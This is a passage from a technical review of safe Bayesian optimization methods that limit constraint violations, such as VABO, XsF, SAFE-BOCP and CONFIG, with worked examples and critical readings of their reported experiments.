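For example, suppose a budget of 10 becomes available evenly over 20 queries, at 0.5 per query. If the first four queries cause no violations, the fifth may use 2.5, which allows an excess of about 1.6 degrees. If it unexpectedly overheats by 2 degrees, it uses 4. The next three queries then have no budget available, and the ninth may use 0.5. VABO with β_t = 1 would have allowed an excess of 2.45 degrees on the sixth query. The slower schedule is useful because a surprise violation suggests that the model is overconfident, and the model can improve during the cautious queries that follow.

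Almost the same proof as before shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total violation cost stays within B and no single query's violation cost exceeds B^max. VABO stops after exceeding its budget, but VACBO continues with an allowance of zero, which makes sense for a machine that has to keep cooling a building.

Long runs weaken the guarantee unless the user lowers ε_t. At 180 seconds per query, the simulated machine makes 100 queries in five hours. Xu and colleagues again used ε_t = 0.01, so the guaranteed probability over 100 queries is only about 37% (0.99^100). Raising it to 90% would require an ε_t of about 0.001, which would move the upper bound in the admission test from about 2.3 to about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean.

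### What the weather tests found

The first test used an artificial sequence of recurring weather conditions, with a limit of 333 K. VACBO used about 12.2% less power on average than a machine with fixed set-points. This average includes the exploratory queries, so it reflects the power actually used during tuning. Safe optimization barely improved on the fixed set-points. Ordinary constrained optimization exceeded the limit by more than 150 K at its worst, which Xu and colleagues rightly call very dangerous. If violations are squared before they count against the budget, that one violation would use up a budget of 10 more than 2,000 times over.

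The second test used weather recorded in Zurich on the afternoon of 2 July 2019. VACBO again used less power than the other methods. It never exceeded the limit by as much as 0.5 K, whereas ordinary constrained optimization exceeded it by at least 2.0 K. VACBO also took the least computing time per query, 11.5 seconds, compared with 28.7 for safe optimization and 97.3 for ordinary constrained optimization. All three times were under the 180 seconds between changes.

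These results are encouraging, but the outdoor temperature varied by only a degree or two in each test, which made the tests easier in that respect. Xu and colleagues set the model's length scale for outdoor temperature to 1 K. With their kernel, a run then gives the model almost no information about the same set-points in weather 3 K warmer (the correlation is about 0.01). A seed that is safe at 29 °C would therefore help little at 33 °C, and VACBO might find no setting it could admit. An operator would need safe set-points for each kind of weather, or a model that assumes weather has a smoother effect. The 2024 paper also does not report the spread over repeated runs.

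The 150 K violation may not fit the temperature model, which Xu and colleagues gave a prior variance of 2. If that variance is in squared kelvins, the temperature at a typical setting should lie within about 1.4 K of the prior mean, and an excess of 150 K should be practically impossible. Either they rescaled the readings first, or the model was badly wrong in part of the search range. If the model was wrong, the formal guarantee doesn't apply, and VACBO's good record comes from avoiding that part of the range.

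### Use on real machines

The VABO paper won a best-paper award at the 2022 American Control Conference, but there is little sign of its use on hardware. In their review, Stenger and colleagues name VABO and the failure budget of Marco and colleagues as examples of optimization with a limited budget. They cite one robotics application, a legged robot that learned to climb, and no later method that limits the size of violations in the same way.

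A real machine would also add measurement noise, which VABO's formulas leave out. Without noise, the model's estimate of g at the seed is exact, so the seed always passes the admission test, but with a noisy thermometer it may fail. Suppose the only reading so far puts the seed 1 degree below the limit, the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the model's prior on the temperature is wide. At ε_t = 0.01, the upper bound is then about 1.3 degrees above the limit. A budget of 10 would cover this, but with a budget of zero VABO would reject the seed, which is the machine's factory setting. The user could avoid this by measuring the seed several times before the search starts, or by always admitting it.

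## A budget for the number of failures

A drill operator with ten spare bits and time for 100 trials needs a limit on the number of failures. VABO can count violations, but it may then allow every setting until the budget is used up. Marco and colleagues designed failures-aware excursion search, or XsF, for such cases. After every query, it adjusts its level of caution based on how many failures and queries remain in the budget.

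XsF minimizes f with at most B failures in T queries, where a failure is a query that breaks at least one constraint. It needs no safe seed, but it must measure f and every constraint at each query, including the failed ones, to fit a Gaussian process to each function.

### Where XsF looks for the minimum

The name comes from excursion sets, which are the sets of settings where a function lies beyond some level. If the level is just above the function's minimum, the function only crosses it near the minimum, so places where a crossing is likely are good places to search. XsF's acquisition function α(x) multiplies the probability density of f(x) at the level by the expected steepness of f there. Since the true minimum is unknown, XsF draws several guesses of it from a distribution that lies entirely below the best measured value, and averages α(x) over them. Early guesses tend to be far below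 the data, and only very uncertain settings could plausibly reach them, so XsF explores. Later guesses are closer to the best measurement, so the search narrows. The mathematical result behind this holds for functions of one variable. *Bayesian Optimization in Robot Learning* (Marco-Valle, 2020), the doctoral thesis of the method's lead author, calls the extension to several variables heuristic and leaves convergence guarantees to future work.

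### Safe search and risky search

Let p(x) be the feasibility probability of x, with all constraints taken together. XsF also keeps a required feasibility probability ρ_t, which changes during the run and determines how it picks the next query:

- **Safe search**, if ρ_t is above 0.5: maximize α(x) among the settings with p(x) ≥ ρ_t.
- **Risky search**, if ρ_t is 0.5 or less: maximize α(x)·p(x) over all settings. This is the weighting that constrained expected improvement uses, with a different score.

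A low ρ_t therefore means more risk. Marco and colleagues write in one sentence that a large ρ_t goes with more tolerance of violations, but their equations imply the opposite.

The user can change the switching point, but 0.5 is a natural choice when there is one constraint. Marco and colleagues give g a prior mean of zero, so far from all the data the model predicts a mean of zero and p(x) is 0.5. Any requirement above 0.5 rules out such settings and keeps the search near settings already found safe. Risky search can jump to a distant area, but the factor p(x) discourages it from returning to areas where it has failed.

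Safe search only works once XsF has found a safe area. Until then, XsF uses risky search whatever the value of ρ_t. This lets it start without a safe seed, but it could use up its failure budget before finding a safe area. For example, if each early query independently has a 20% chance of being safe, the chance that the first ten all fail is about 11%.

### How XsF adjusts its caution

The controller works with the transformed value z_t = Φ⁻¹(ρ_t), which is 0 when ρ_t is 0.5. The user sets a cautious target, usually ρ = 0.99, and a risky one, usually ρ = 0.01. On the transformed scale these are z_safe = 2.33 and z_risk = −2.33. After query t, the controller adds to z_t the amount

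u_t = (z_safe − z_t) · F_t / ΔB_t + (z_risk − z_t) · ΔB_t / (2ΔT_t)

where F_t is 1 if the query failed and 0 otherwise, ΔB_t is the number of failures left in the budget, and ΔT_t is the number of queries left.

The z_safe term pushes toward caution and acts only after a failure. It moves 1/ΔB_t of the way to the cautious target, so each failure has a larger effect as the budget shrinks. The z_risk term pushes toward risk after every query, most strongly when many failures remain in the budget and few queries are left.

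The formula doesn't apply in two situations. Once the budget is used up, XsF sets ρ to 0.99 for the rest of the run. If more failures remain in the budget than queries remain in the run, the search can't exceed the budget, so XsF sets ρ to 0.01.

The drill operator has a budget of B = 10 failures in T = 100 queries. Suppose ρ starts at 0.1, the value that Marco and colleagues used, so z = −1.28. If the first query is safe, ten failures and 99 queries are left, and z changes by −1.04 × 10/198, or about −0.05, which lowers ρ slightly to 0.09. If the first query fails, nine failures are left. The change toward caution is then 3.61/9, or about 0.40, and the change toward risk is again about −0.05, so ρ rises to about 0.18.

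If XsF has already found a safe area and then every query fails from the start, the required probability develops as follows:

| Failures so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ after the last one | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.989 | 0.99 |

XsF switches to safe search after the fourth failure, with six left. The first safe search, at ρ = 0.55, can still choose a setting with a 45% chance of failure. Two safe queries are then enough to lower ρ below 0.5 again and restart risky search.

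Below 0.5, the exact value of ρ has no effect on which setting XsF picks, because ρ doesn't appear in the risky search rule. It only affects how many failures are needed before XsF returns to safe search. The drop from 0.10 to 0.09 after a safe query therefore doesn't affect the next query.

When a failure leaves only one in the budget, the pull toward caution covers the whole distance to the target. This sends ρ close to 0.99 from any earlier value, unless the run is nearly over. The pull toward risk then slowly reverses the change. If there are no new failures, the distance between z and z_risk shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of queries left, so ρ is back at 0.5 when a quarter of those queries remain. If the ninth failure happens with 50 queries to go, XsF starts taking large risks again with about 12 to go. Using the last failure makes sense because it has no use once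 the run is over, but if a risky query reveals a new safe area that late, few queries remain to search it.

### Whether the limit is strict

Marco and colleagues define the problem with a strict limit of B failures. No single query can exceed this limit while at least one failure is left, whereas a single query can exceed the cost budget of Xu and colleagues even when some of it remains.

XsF can exceed the budget because it continues to make queries after the Bth failure. Each query only has to satisfy p(x) ≥ 0.99, so it may fail with a probability of up to 1%. If 50 queries remain, the chance of at least one more failure can be as high as 39% (1 − 0.99^50). The chance is lower if many of the chosen settings are well inside the safe area, but good settings often lie near its boundary.

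Choosing settings differently wouldn't solve this completely. A Gaussian process never gives an untried setting a feasibility probability of exactly 1, so trying any new setting after the Bth failure risks exceeding the limit. Marco-Valle acknowledges that a search can guarantee zero failures only probabilistically, even in safety-critical applications.

An operator who really has only ten drill bits has a few options. Stopping after the tenth failure guarantees that there are no more than ten, but gives up the remaining queries. Raising the cautious target from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the risk over 50 queries from 39% to about 5%, but safe search must then keep the predicted mean 3.1 standard deviations below the constraint limit instead of 2.3. The operator could also set XsF's budget to nine. Once those nine failures are used up, it would take two more to exceed ten, and the chance of that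 in 50 queries is at most 9%.

All these percentages depend on the model being right. Marco and colleagues refit the length scales and variance of the Gaussian processes after every query, and with few data points the fit can be poor. If the fitted model is too smooth, it will underestimate the uncertainty about settings near the edge of the safe area, and the real failure rate there could be well above 1%.

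The final answer also carries a small risk. XsF returns the setting with the lowest predicted f among all those with p(x) ≥ 0.99, and it may never have tried that setting.

### Results on test functions

Marco and colleagues compared XsF with constrained expected improvement and predictive entropy search with constraints, neither of which accounts for a failure budget. Predictive entropy search picks the query that should reveal the most about where the best safe setting is. They stopped both methods when the budget ran out and used the regret at that point.

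Two of the objectives were standard test functions, the six-dimensional Hartmann function and the ten-dimensional Michalewicz function, with T = 100 and B = 10. A third test used three-dimensional functions drawn at random from the Gaussian process itself, so the model was correct, and allowed 15 failures. The table gives averages and standard deviations over 50 runs. "Safe" is the number of safe queries as a percentage of T.

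| Method | Hartmann: regret | Safe (%) | Michalewicz: regret | Safe (%) | Random functions: regret | Safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XsF | 0.09 ± 0.14 | 90 ± 16 | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 28 ± 7 | 0.30 ± 0.51 | 52 ± 15 |
| Predictive entropy search | 0.14 ± 0.22 | 61 ± 29 | 0.74 ± 0.07 | 16 ± 5 | 1.32 ± 0.62 | 14 ± 6 |
| Constrained expected improvement | 0.33 ± 0.35 | 68 ± 30 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 15 ± 3 | 0.71 ± 0.61 | 21 ± 19 |

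XsF had the lowest average regret in all three tests, but the results vary widely between runs. On the Hartmann function, its lead over constrained expected improvement is clear, at about 4.5 standard errors if the runs are independent. Its lead over predictive entropy search is only about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. On the Michalewicz function, XsF's lead is statistically clearer but too small to matter much, since no method got close to the minimum.

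Each safe percentage is the number of safe queries divided by the planned 100, even if the run ended early. Constrained expected improvement scored 68% on the Hartmann function, so an average run had about 68 safe queries. It had at most ten unsafe ones, because it had to stop at ten failures, so at least 87% of the queries it made were safe. Its low score mostly reflects queries lost by stopping early rather than frequent failures. Losing those queries is still a real disadvantage when the budget is strict.

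By the same arithmetic, XsF's runs on the Michalewicz function must either have stopped long before 100 queries or have gone far over the budget. A run that completes 100 queries with no more than ten failures scores at least 90%, but XsF averaged 28%. If its runs stopped at the tenth failure, they lasted about 38 queries on average. On the random functions, XsF averaged 52%, while a complete run within the budget would score at least 85%. The model was correct in that test, so a poor fit can't explain the result. Marco and colleagues describe XsF as continuing cautiously after the budget runs out, which is hard to reconcile with these averages, and they don't report how often it exceeded the limit. The experiments therefore provide little evidence that XsF can finish a long run within its budget.

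It is also unclear how much the controller contributed, because XsF differs from constrained expected improvement in both its controller and its acquisition function. In Marco and colleagues' tests without constraints, the acquisition function alone reached a regret of 0.02 on the Hartmann function, compared with 0.34 for the next best method and 0.75 for ordinary expected improvement. The better acquisition function could therefore explain much of XsF's lead. Running XsF with ρ fixed, or giving expected improvement the same controller, would separate the two effects, but Marco and colleagues report neither test.

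The constraint in the Hartmann and Michalewicz tests was not well suited to showing the benefit of jumping to a new safe area either. Its unsafe areas never touch, so the safe settings around them form one connected region. A cautious method could in principle reach all of it without crossing an unsafe area. Marco and colleagues did not compare against SafeOpt or another zero-budget method.

### Neural networks, a cart-pole and a climbing robot

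Two further tests were closer to practical use. In one, Marco and colleagues compressed a small neural network that recognizes handwritten digits, aiming to minimize its error while keeping its size below 15 kB. XsF tuned the penalty on size, the learning rate and the number of neurons. Each query took about 25 minutes of training, so a run of 20 queries took more than eight hours. The budget allowed five failures, where a failure was a network that exceeded the size limit.

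XsF had the lowest average regret and the smallest spread over five runs. Its best network had an error of 0.76% and a theoretical size of 12.4 kB, 553 times smaller than the original. However, five runs is a small sample, and an oversized network only wastes training time.

The other test was a simulated cart-pole, a cart on a rail that has to balance a pole. XsF tuned the controller's four gains, with T = 100 and B = 15. A setting failed if the cart moved past the end of the rail during the trial. On a real machine, this would trigger an emergency stop and somebody would have to reset it, so limiting the number of failures also limits interruptions. On average over ten runs, XsF found a better controller than the other two methods.

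Excursion search has since been used on a real robot, the climbing robot that Stenger and colleagues cite. *Learning to Climb* (2022) fits Gaussian processes to both the reward and the constraints, with the obstacle's height as an extra input, and uses excursion search to choose the next trial.

### Planning several queries ahead

XsF's controller is a rule of thumb. Marco and colleagues chose its two pulls because they move ρ in sensible directions, without calculating how much a failure now would hurt the rest of the search. Dynamic programming can express that calculation. Let V(n, b, D) be the lowest value of f that the search can expect to reach at a safe setting, given n queries left, b failures left and data D. Then, for b of at least 1,

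V(n, b, D) = min over x of { p(x) · E[V(n−1, b, D′) | safe] + (1 − p(x)) · E[V(n−1, b−1, D′) | failure] }

where D′ is the data after querying x. For the same data, the difference between having b − 1 and b failures left is the price of a failure. When there are at least as many failures left as queries, the price is zero, as in XsF's rule for that case. It can be high when one failure is left and the model suggests that a better safe area exists elsewhere.

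An exact solution is infeasible for realistic problems because the number of possible futures multiplies with every query. With ten candidate settings and five simulated outcomes for each, looking three queries ahead gives 125,000 branches. Stenger and colleagues consider methods that look several queries ahead very promising, but these methods require a lot of computation, and most work in control and robotics still plans one query at a time. XsF and VABO do too, although their rules take the remaining budget into account.

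The closest planning methods address related limits. Marco and colleagues mention 2017 work by Lam and Willcox that uses dynamic programming to account for how many queries remain, but sets no limit on failures. *Two-step Lookahead Bayesian Optimization with Inequality Constraints* (2021) looks two queries ahead, and *A Nonmyopic Approach to Cost-Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2021) plans under a budget for query costs.

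COPEx, a more recent method from *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026), also has a cost budget. It chooses experiments by searching a tree of possible future results. Planning ahead improved its accuracy in one comparison. But with larger budgets and longer sequences, a version that planned only one step did equally well, because the budget restricted only the last few steps.

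A failure budget would cause the same problem. With ten failures left, a search that looks three queries ahead can't run out within its planning horizon, so the budget wouldn't affect its choices. That would change only when two or fewer failures were left, whereas XsF becomes more cautious from the first failure. For cost budgets, the COPEx paper suggests a remedy that it credits to Astudillo and colleagues (2021). Before each decision, the planner simulates several future queries with a rule that takes little compute and adds up their cost. It then uses that total as its budget instead of the full remaining budget, so the limit can affect decisions early in the run.

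## Holding the share of unsafe queries below a chosen rate

VABO and XsF both use the Gaussian process to judge how risky a query is, so their safety estimates are wrong whenever the model is wrong. SafeOpt's proof needs a bound on the norm of g, which is rarely known. SAFE-BOCP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, avoids both problems in exchange for a target violation rate α above zero. It keeps the share of unsafe queries at or below α for any constraint function, even one that the model fits badly, by counting violations and becoming more cautious after each one.

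### Online conformal prediction

The idea comes from forecasting. Suppose a forecaster publishes a range for tomorrow's temperature every day and wants the true value to fall outside it on only 10% of days. A statistical model suggests a range, but the model may be poor, or the climate may change. Online conformal prediction corrects the range using only the record of hits and misses, widening the next range after a miss and narrowing it slightly after a hit.

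The original version comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. At step t, the forecaster asks the model for a range with a nominal miss rate of a_t, then checks the outcome. With err_t equal to 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, the next nominal rate is

a_{t+1} = a_t + γ(α − err_t)

where γ is the step size. With α = 0.1, nine hits cancel one miss.

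Over T steps, the actual miss rate differs from α by at most (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ)/(γT), whatever the data look like. The proof starts by bounding a_t. If a_t falls below zero, the forecaster gives an infinitely wide range, which cannot miss, so a_t rises again. If a_t goes above one, the range is empty and must miss, so a_t falls. So a_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which limits its total change over T steps. That change equals γ times the difference between αT and the number of misses, so dividing by γT gives the bound on the miss rate.

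This bound is weak for short runs when the step is small. Gibbs and Candès forecast the volatility of share prices with γ = 0.005 and a₁ = 0.1, which makes the bound 181/T. It doesn't restrict the miss rate over the first 200 trading days and takes about 18,100 days to shrink to one percentage point. The method did much better in practice. Its miss rate over two-year windows stayed about as close to 10% as random variation allows, even for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a version with a fixed nominal rate failed. A larger step adapts faster but makes the ranges swing between too narrow and too wide.

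Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, applied the same kind of update directly to decisions, such as how much distance a robot keeps from pedestrians. They point out that this requires a safe option to fall back on. A forecaster always has one, because it can give an infinitely wide range, but a robot may not. In Bayesian optimization, the safe seed is the fallback.

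### How SAFE-BOCP sets its caution

SAFE-BOCP is SafeOpt with a different rule for β, the number of standard deviations in the bound μ_g + βσ_g. SafeOpt calculates β in advance from the assumed norm and the noise. SAFE-BOCP calculates it from a running score called the excess violation rate, written Δα. With the signs reversed to fit the cooling machine, each round has four steps:

1. Set err_t to 1 if the last query was unsafe, g(x_t) > 0, and to 0 otherwise.
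2. Update the excess: Δα_{t+1} = Δα_t + η(err_t − α_algo), where η is the step size and α_algo is an internal target slightly below α.
3. Set β_{t+1} = Φ⁻¹((1 + Δα_{t+1})/2), replacing Δα_{t+1} in this formula by 0 if it is negative and by 1 if it is above 1.
4. Let SafeOpt choose the next query from the seed and the settings with μ_g + βσ_g ≤ 0.

β is 0.67 at an excess of 0.5, 1.64 at 0.9, and 2.58 at 0.99. At 1, β is infinite, so no setting outside the seed can pass and the search has to return to it. The steep rise near 1 follows a suggestion by Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022) in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*. They used such nonlinear functions to widen forecast ranges faster after a sudden change in the data.

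At an excess of 0 or below, β is zero, and the search admits every setting whose predicted mean is safe, even if its predicted probability of being safe is barely above 50%. A starting excess of 0 is therefore risky. With a prior mean of zero, a squared exponential kernel and one safe reading at the seed, the predicted mean is slightly on the safe side everywhere, so the search can make its first query at any setting. Any starting value below 1 is allowed, and 0.95 would give a more usual β of 1.96.

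### Why the rate stays below the target

Adding up the updates in step 2 and rearranging gives

violation rate = α_algo + (Δα_{T+1} − Δα₁)/(ηT)

The rate can only be high if the excess ends high. But a violation can only happen when the excess is below 1, because otherwise the search is at the seed, and one violation adds η(1 − α_algo). The excess therefore always stays below 1 + η(1 − α_algo). Zhang and colleagues put this limit into the formula and choose the internal target that makes the result equal to α:

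α_algo = (αT − 1 − (1 − Δα₁)/η) / (T − 1)

For example, take T = 100 queries, α = 0.1, a step size of 2 and a starting excess of 0. The internal target is 8.5/99, or about 0.086. A violation raises the excess by 1.83 and a safe query lowers it by 0.17. If the first query is unsafe and all later ones are safe, caution develops as follows:

| Safe queries since the violation | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
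|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess Δα | 1.83 | 1.14 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| β | ∞ | ∞ | 2.17 | 1.28 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0 |

The search makes five queries at the seed and then resumes about as cautiously as a search with β fixed at 2. After six more safe queries, it has no safety margin left.

Suppose the model is so bad that every query away from the seed is unsafe. Violations can happen at queries 1, 7, 19, 31, 42, 54, 66, 77 and 89, and the other 91 queries go to the seed. The rate is 9%, as promised, but the search has found no safe point other than the seed.

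The proof also requires the internal target to be positive. If it is negative, the excess rises even after safe queries and can exceed the limit. Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for any α above zero, but it can fail in a short run. With T = 10, α = 0.1, a step size η of 0.2 and a starting excess of 0, the internal target is −0.56. The search can then make four violations in a row before it retreats, a rate of 40%. To rule this out when the excess starts at 0, the run has to be longer than (1 + 1/η)/α queries. For α = 0.1, this is 15 queries with a step size of 2 and 60 with a step size of 0.2.

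### What a rate limit leaves open

The guarantee applies to the whole run, so violations can still come in bursts. The excess has no lower limit, so a series of safe queries leaves room for later violations. In the example with 100 queries, 50 safe ones lower the excess to −8.6, and six violations in a row can then occur before the search retreats. A smaller step size allows bursts earlier. With a step size of 0.2, the first six queries can all be unsafe.

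Feldman and colleagues found similar bursts in forecasting, where ranges that missed 10% of the time tended to miss several times in a row. They dealt with this by applying the update to the number of consecutive misses, which also kept the overall miss rate within its limit. The same change might work for an optimizer, but Zhang and colleagues did not try it.

The rate also doesn't measure the size of violations, but the update could account for it, because the result of Lekeufack and colleagues holds for any loss between 0 and 1. If err_t were the size of the violation divided by the largest possible size, the update would limit the average size. However, the user would then have to know how large a violation can get, which is an assumption about g.

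Zhang and colleagues prove nothing about how good the final setting is. A search that never left the seed would satisfy the guarantee, as would an ordinary constrained search that returned to the seed permanently after its tenth violation in a run of 100. This second method is simpler than SAFE-BOCP and also works for any g, as long as the readings are exact. SAFE-BOCP's extra complexity is justified only if it finds better settings or spreads violations more evenly, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare the two.

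The setting that SAFE-BOCP returns at the end may be unsafe. It returns the setting with the best pessimistic estimate of performance in the last safe set. If the excess is at or below zero by then, that setting can be an untried one whose probability of being safe, under the model, is only slightly above one half. An operator should probably choose among the settings that have already proved safe instead.

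### Noisy measurements

For noisy readings, Zhang and colleagues add a margin ω and count a query as a violation unless its reading is at least ω below the limit. They choose ω so that each truly unsafe query is counted with probability at least (1 − δ)^(1/T). With probability at least 1 − δ, all the unsafe queries in a run are then counted, so the true rate is at most α.

This makes the search much more cautious. For the cooling machine with a thermometer error of 1 degree, T = 100 and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 3.1 degrees. A setting that is truly 1 degree under the limit then counts as a violation 98% of the time. A setting has to be about 4.4 degrees under the limit to count as safe nine times out of ten. If the best settings lie close to the limit, the search can use up its allowance of violations without ever overheating the machine.

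Queries at the seed can also count as violations. These violations prolong the retreat to the seed, possibly forever, but don't weaken the guarantee. If the seed is a factory setting 1 degree under the limit, almost every reading there raises the excess, and the search is unlikely to leave again.

If the user doesn't know the bound on large measurement errors that sets the margin, Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating it from noise samples. This is hardly practical for long runs, because the estimate must be accurate to within about 0.1 percentage points in this example. Their formula requires more than 300,000 samples, and with only that number, the guaranteed probability falls from 90% to about 45%. Even a 25-query run requires almost 20,000 samples.

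### Tests against SafeOpt

Zhang and colleagues first used a one-dimensional problem in which they knew the true norm of the constraint function. They maximized f and measured success by the optimality ratio, which is the value of f at the final setting divided by the best safe value. The results are averages over 1,000 runs with a step size of 2.

When SafeOpt had the right kernel and a norm bound at least as large as the true norm, it made no violations, as its theory predicts. After 20 queries it reached an optimality ratio of about 83%, compared with 84.5% for SAFE-BOCP with a 10% target. Permitting some violations therefore improved the ratio very little here, perhaps partly because the run was so short. If the excess starts at 0, the internal target for 20 queries is only 0.026, and a violation on the first query sends the search back to the seed for the remaining 19.

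SafeOpt's violation rate went above 10% when the norm bound was too small and when the kernel was wrong. The wrong kernel had a length scale three times too long, which suits a much smoother function than the real one. SAFE-BOCP kept its violation rate below 10% in every case. It scored 87.5% with the wrong kernel, slightly better than with the right one. SafeOpt scored higher, but only by violating the constraint more often than the target allowed.

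A longer test used the wrong kernel, 50 queries and a 30% target for unsafe queries. SAFE-BOCP stayed within the target throughout and reached 97.5% by query 20. SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5% by query 25, by which point more than 30% of its queries had been unsafe. This is SAFE-BOCP's best result, because it was both safer and more successful than SafeOpt. But a 30% target would be far too high for most machines.

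With noisy readings, 25 queries and the right kernel, SafeOpt and SAFE-BOCP both met their targets, and their optimality ratios differed by no more than 5%. With the wrong kernel, SafeOpt met its target only when the noise variance was at least 0.1. More noise makes SafeOpt safer because its β increases with the noise. SafeOpt's target was stricter, since it had to complete 90% of its runs without a violation, while SAFE-BOCP was allowed up to two violations in 25 queries.

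The two applications gave similar results. In the first, the algorithm recommended films to ten people from the MovieLens dataset, 100 times each, and a recommendation was unsafe if the person had rated the film below 4 out of 5. Nobody knows the true norm for such a problem, so Zhang and colleagues set SafeOpt's bound to 3, and SafeOpt made unsafe recommendations. SAFE-BOCP kept the share of unsafe recommendations within each target they tried. Its fallback was a single film the person had rated 4, so whenever it fell back, it recommended that film again, and each repeat counted as a safe query.

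The other application was a simulated chemical reactor, where the task was to find a temperature and pH that gave a high yield while keeping the selectivity at least as high as the yield. Over 50 queries, SAFE-BOCP met its target at every noise level, but SafeOpt did so only when the noise was large.

These tests support the claim that SAFE-BOCP keeps the share of unsafe queries below the chosen rate when SafeOpt's assumptions fail. They are less informative about how well it optimizes, because they compared it only with SafeOpt. Zhang and colleagues mention the failure budget of Marco and colleagues but did not test against it.

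### When the standard of safety is never observed

So far, each query has shown how far the setting is from a known limit. In medicine, a new treatment may instead have to do no worse than the standard one. Each patient gets only one of the two treatments, so nobody can observe the difference. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, July 2026) extended SAFE-BOCP to such cases.

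They replace the missing outcome with an upper bound calculated from past patients who had the standard treatment. For example, they train a model on half of these patients to predict the outcome, then measure its errors on the other half, the calibration set. If a new patient resembles the past ones, their outcome under the standard treatment will be at most the model's prediction plus a high quantile of these errors, with probability at least 1 − ε. This method is called split conformal prediction. The guarantee holds even if the model predicts poorly, although the bound is then higher.

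Suppose the model predicts that the standard drug would lower a patient's blood pressure by 12 points. The calibration set has 99 patients, and ε is 0.01. The quantile is then the largest of the 99 errors, say 15 points, so the bound is 27. With a tolerance of 5 points, the new drug has to lower the pressure by at least 22. A reduction of 20 counts as a violation, although it is 8 points better than the prediction for the standard drug. With fewer than 99 calibration patients, the bound would be infinite and every new treatment would count as a violation.

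The bound can be wrong with probability ε, so Avery and colleagues lower the target for counted violations from α to α′ = (α − ε)/(1 − ε). For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, α′ is about 0.091. It falls quickly if the constraint has several unobserved parts. With α = 0.05 and four such parts at ε = 0.01 each, α′ is only about 0.01.

The result is weaker than the original guarantee. The online update limits the counted violations in every run, but the bound on the standard outcome holds only on average. All the bounds in a run use the same calibration set, so an unlucky set can make many of them too low at once. The formula for α′ also in effect assumes that counted and uncounted violations are independent. Without that assumption, the safe choice is α′ = α − ε, which is 0.09 here and makes little practical difference.

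Avery and colleagues tested the method with α = 0.1 on the film ratings and the reactor, with ten random seeds each. In the film test, the aim was to recommend less popular films that people would like nearly as much as one of the five most popular. Counted violations stayed below 10% in both applications, and only a few of them were real. A version that knew the true standard outcome came closer to 10%, and Bayesian optimization without a constraint went far above it. With a larger tolerance, the method returned to the standard treatment less often and did better on the objective. Avery and colleagues did not test the simpler option of using the prediction itself as the standard outcome, so it is unclear how much of the method's caution was necessary.

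The method depends on past patients resembling new ones. If the trial moves to a hospital with older patients, the calibration set must weight older patients more heavily. In synthetic tests, violations stayed below the limit when the weights were right, even if the population changed halfway through. When Avery and colleagues ignored the change, the guarantee failed, and an early change did the most harm. With poor predictions or noisy data, violations stayed within the limit, but the search returned to the standard treatment more often. Avery and colleagues warn that limiting the violation rate is not enough alone for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

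### Limiting the risk in each round

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the expected violations in every round instead of the rate over the whole run. The optimizer draws its next query from a probability distribution. The method starts with a safe distribution, whose share of unsafe queries is known to be at most α, and a more ambitious one that may be unsafe. It combines them by following the ambitious distribution but capping each setting's probability at some multiple of its probability under the safe one.

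The method starts with a low multiple and raises it step by step. At each step, it reweights the results of past queries to estimate how many violations the compromise would cause, and stops before a cautious version of this estimate exceeds α. Like SAFE-BOCP, the method needs no assumptions about the constraint function, but it needs a safe starting point.

Prinster and colleagues tested this on a synthetic version of protein design, in which a small language model proposed sequences and many sequences were infeasible. Without a limit, the infeasible share soon rose above 80%. Limits above 60% gave slightly better final results than no limit, probably because the search wasted fewer evaluations. The guarantee holds on average over possible datasets, with a small extra term that depends on how much the chosen multiple changes when one past result changes. It also assumes exact weights, which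 take too long to compute in practice, so the experiments used approximations.

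## Optimistic constraint estimates and bounds on total violation

CONFIG, the algorithm from *Constrained Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-box Functions*, doesn't need the safe seed that VABO and SAFE-BOCP require. It allows every setting that might be safe, whereas SafeOpt allows only settings that almost certainly are. The paper also proves a limit on how fast the positive cumulative violation can grow.

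### The CONFIG rule

CONFIG judges safety by the lower bound on g, where SafeOpt uses the upper bound. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the lower bounds l_f = μ_f − βσ_f and l_g = μ_g − βσ_g at every setting.
2. If l_g is above zero everywhere, declare that no safe setting exists.
3. Otherwise, query the setting with the smallest l_f among those with l_g ≤ 0. If there are several constraints, a setting must pass this test for each one.
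4. Add the new readings to the models.

The test in step 3 is the same as requiring a feasibility probability of at least Φ(−β), which is 0.13% for β = 3, the value used in CONFIG's experiments. SafeOpt with the same β requires at least 99.87%.

Suppose the model predicts that the cooling machine will run 8 degrees too hot at some setting, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The setting has about a 5% chance of being feasible, so constrained expected improvement would cut its score by 95%. CONFIG admits the setting without penalty, and whether it tries the setting then depends only on the optimistic estimate of power.

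Before the first run, the model gives g a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 degrees at every setting. The lower bound is −30 degrees everywhere, so CONFIG can start at any setting. SafeOpt uses the upper bound, which is +30 degrees everywhere, so it couldn't start without a setting already known to be safe.

CONFIG learns which settings are unsafe by trying them. If the first run overheats the machine by 5 degrees and the thermometer is accurate, the new lower bound excludes only settings whose correlation with the first is above 0.986. If the first run overheats it by 20 degrees, the bound excludes all those above 0.83. A small violation therefore rules out a much smaller area than a large one, so the search may make several small violations close together.

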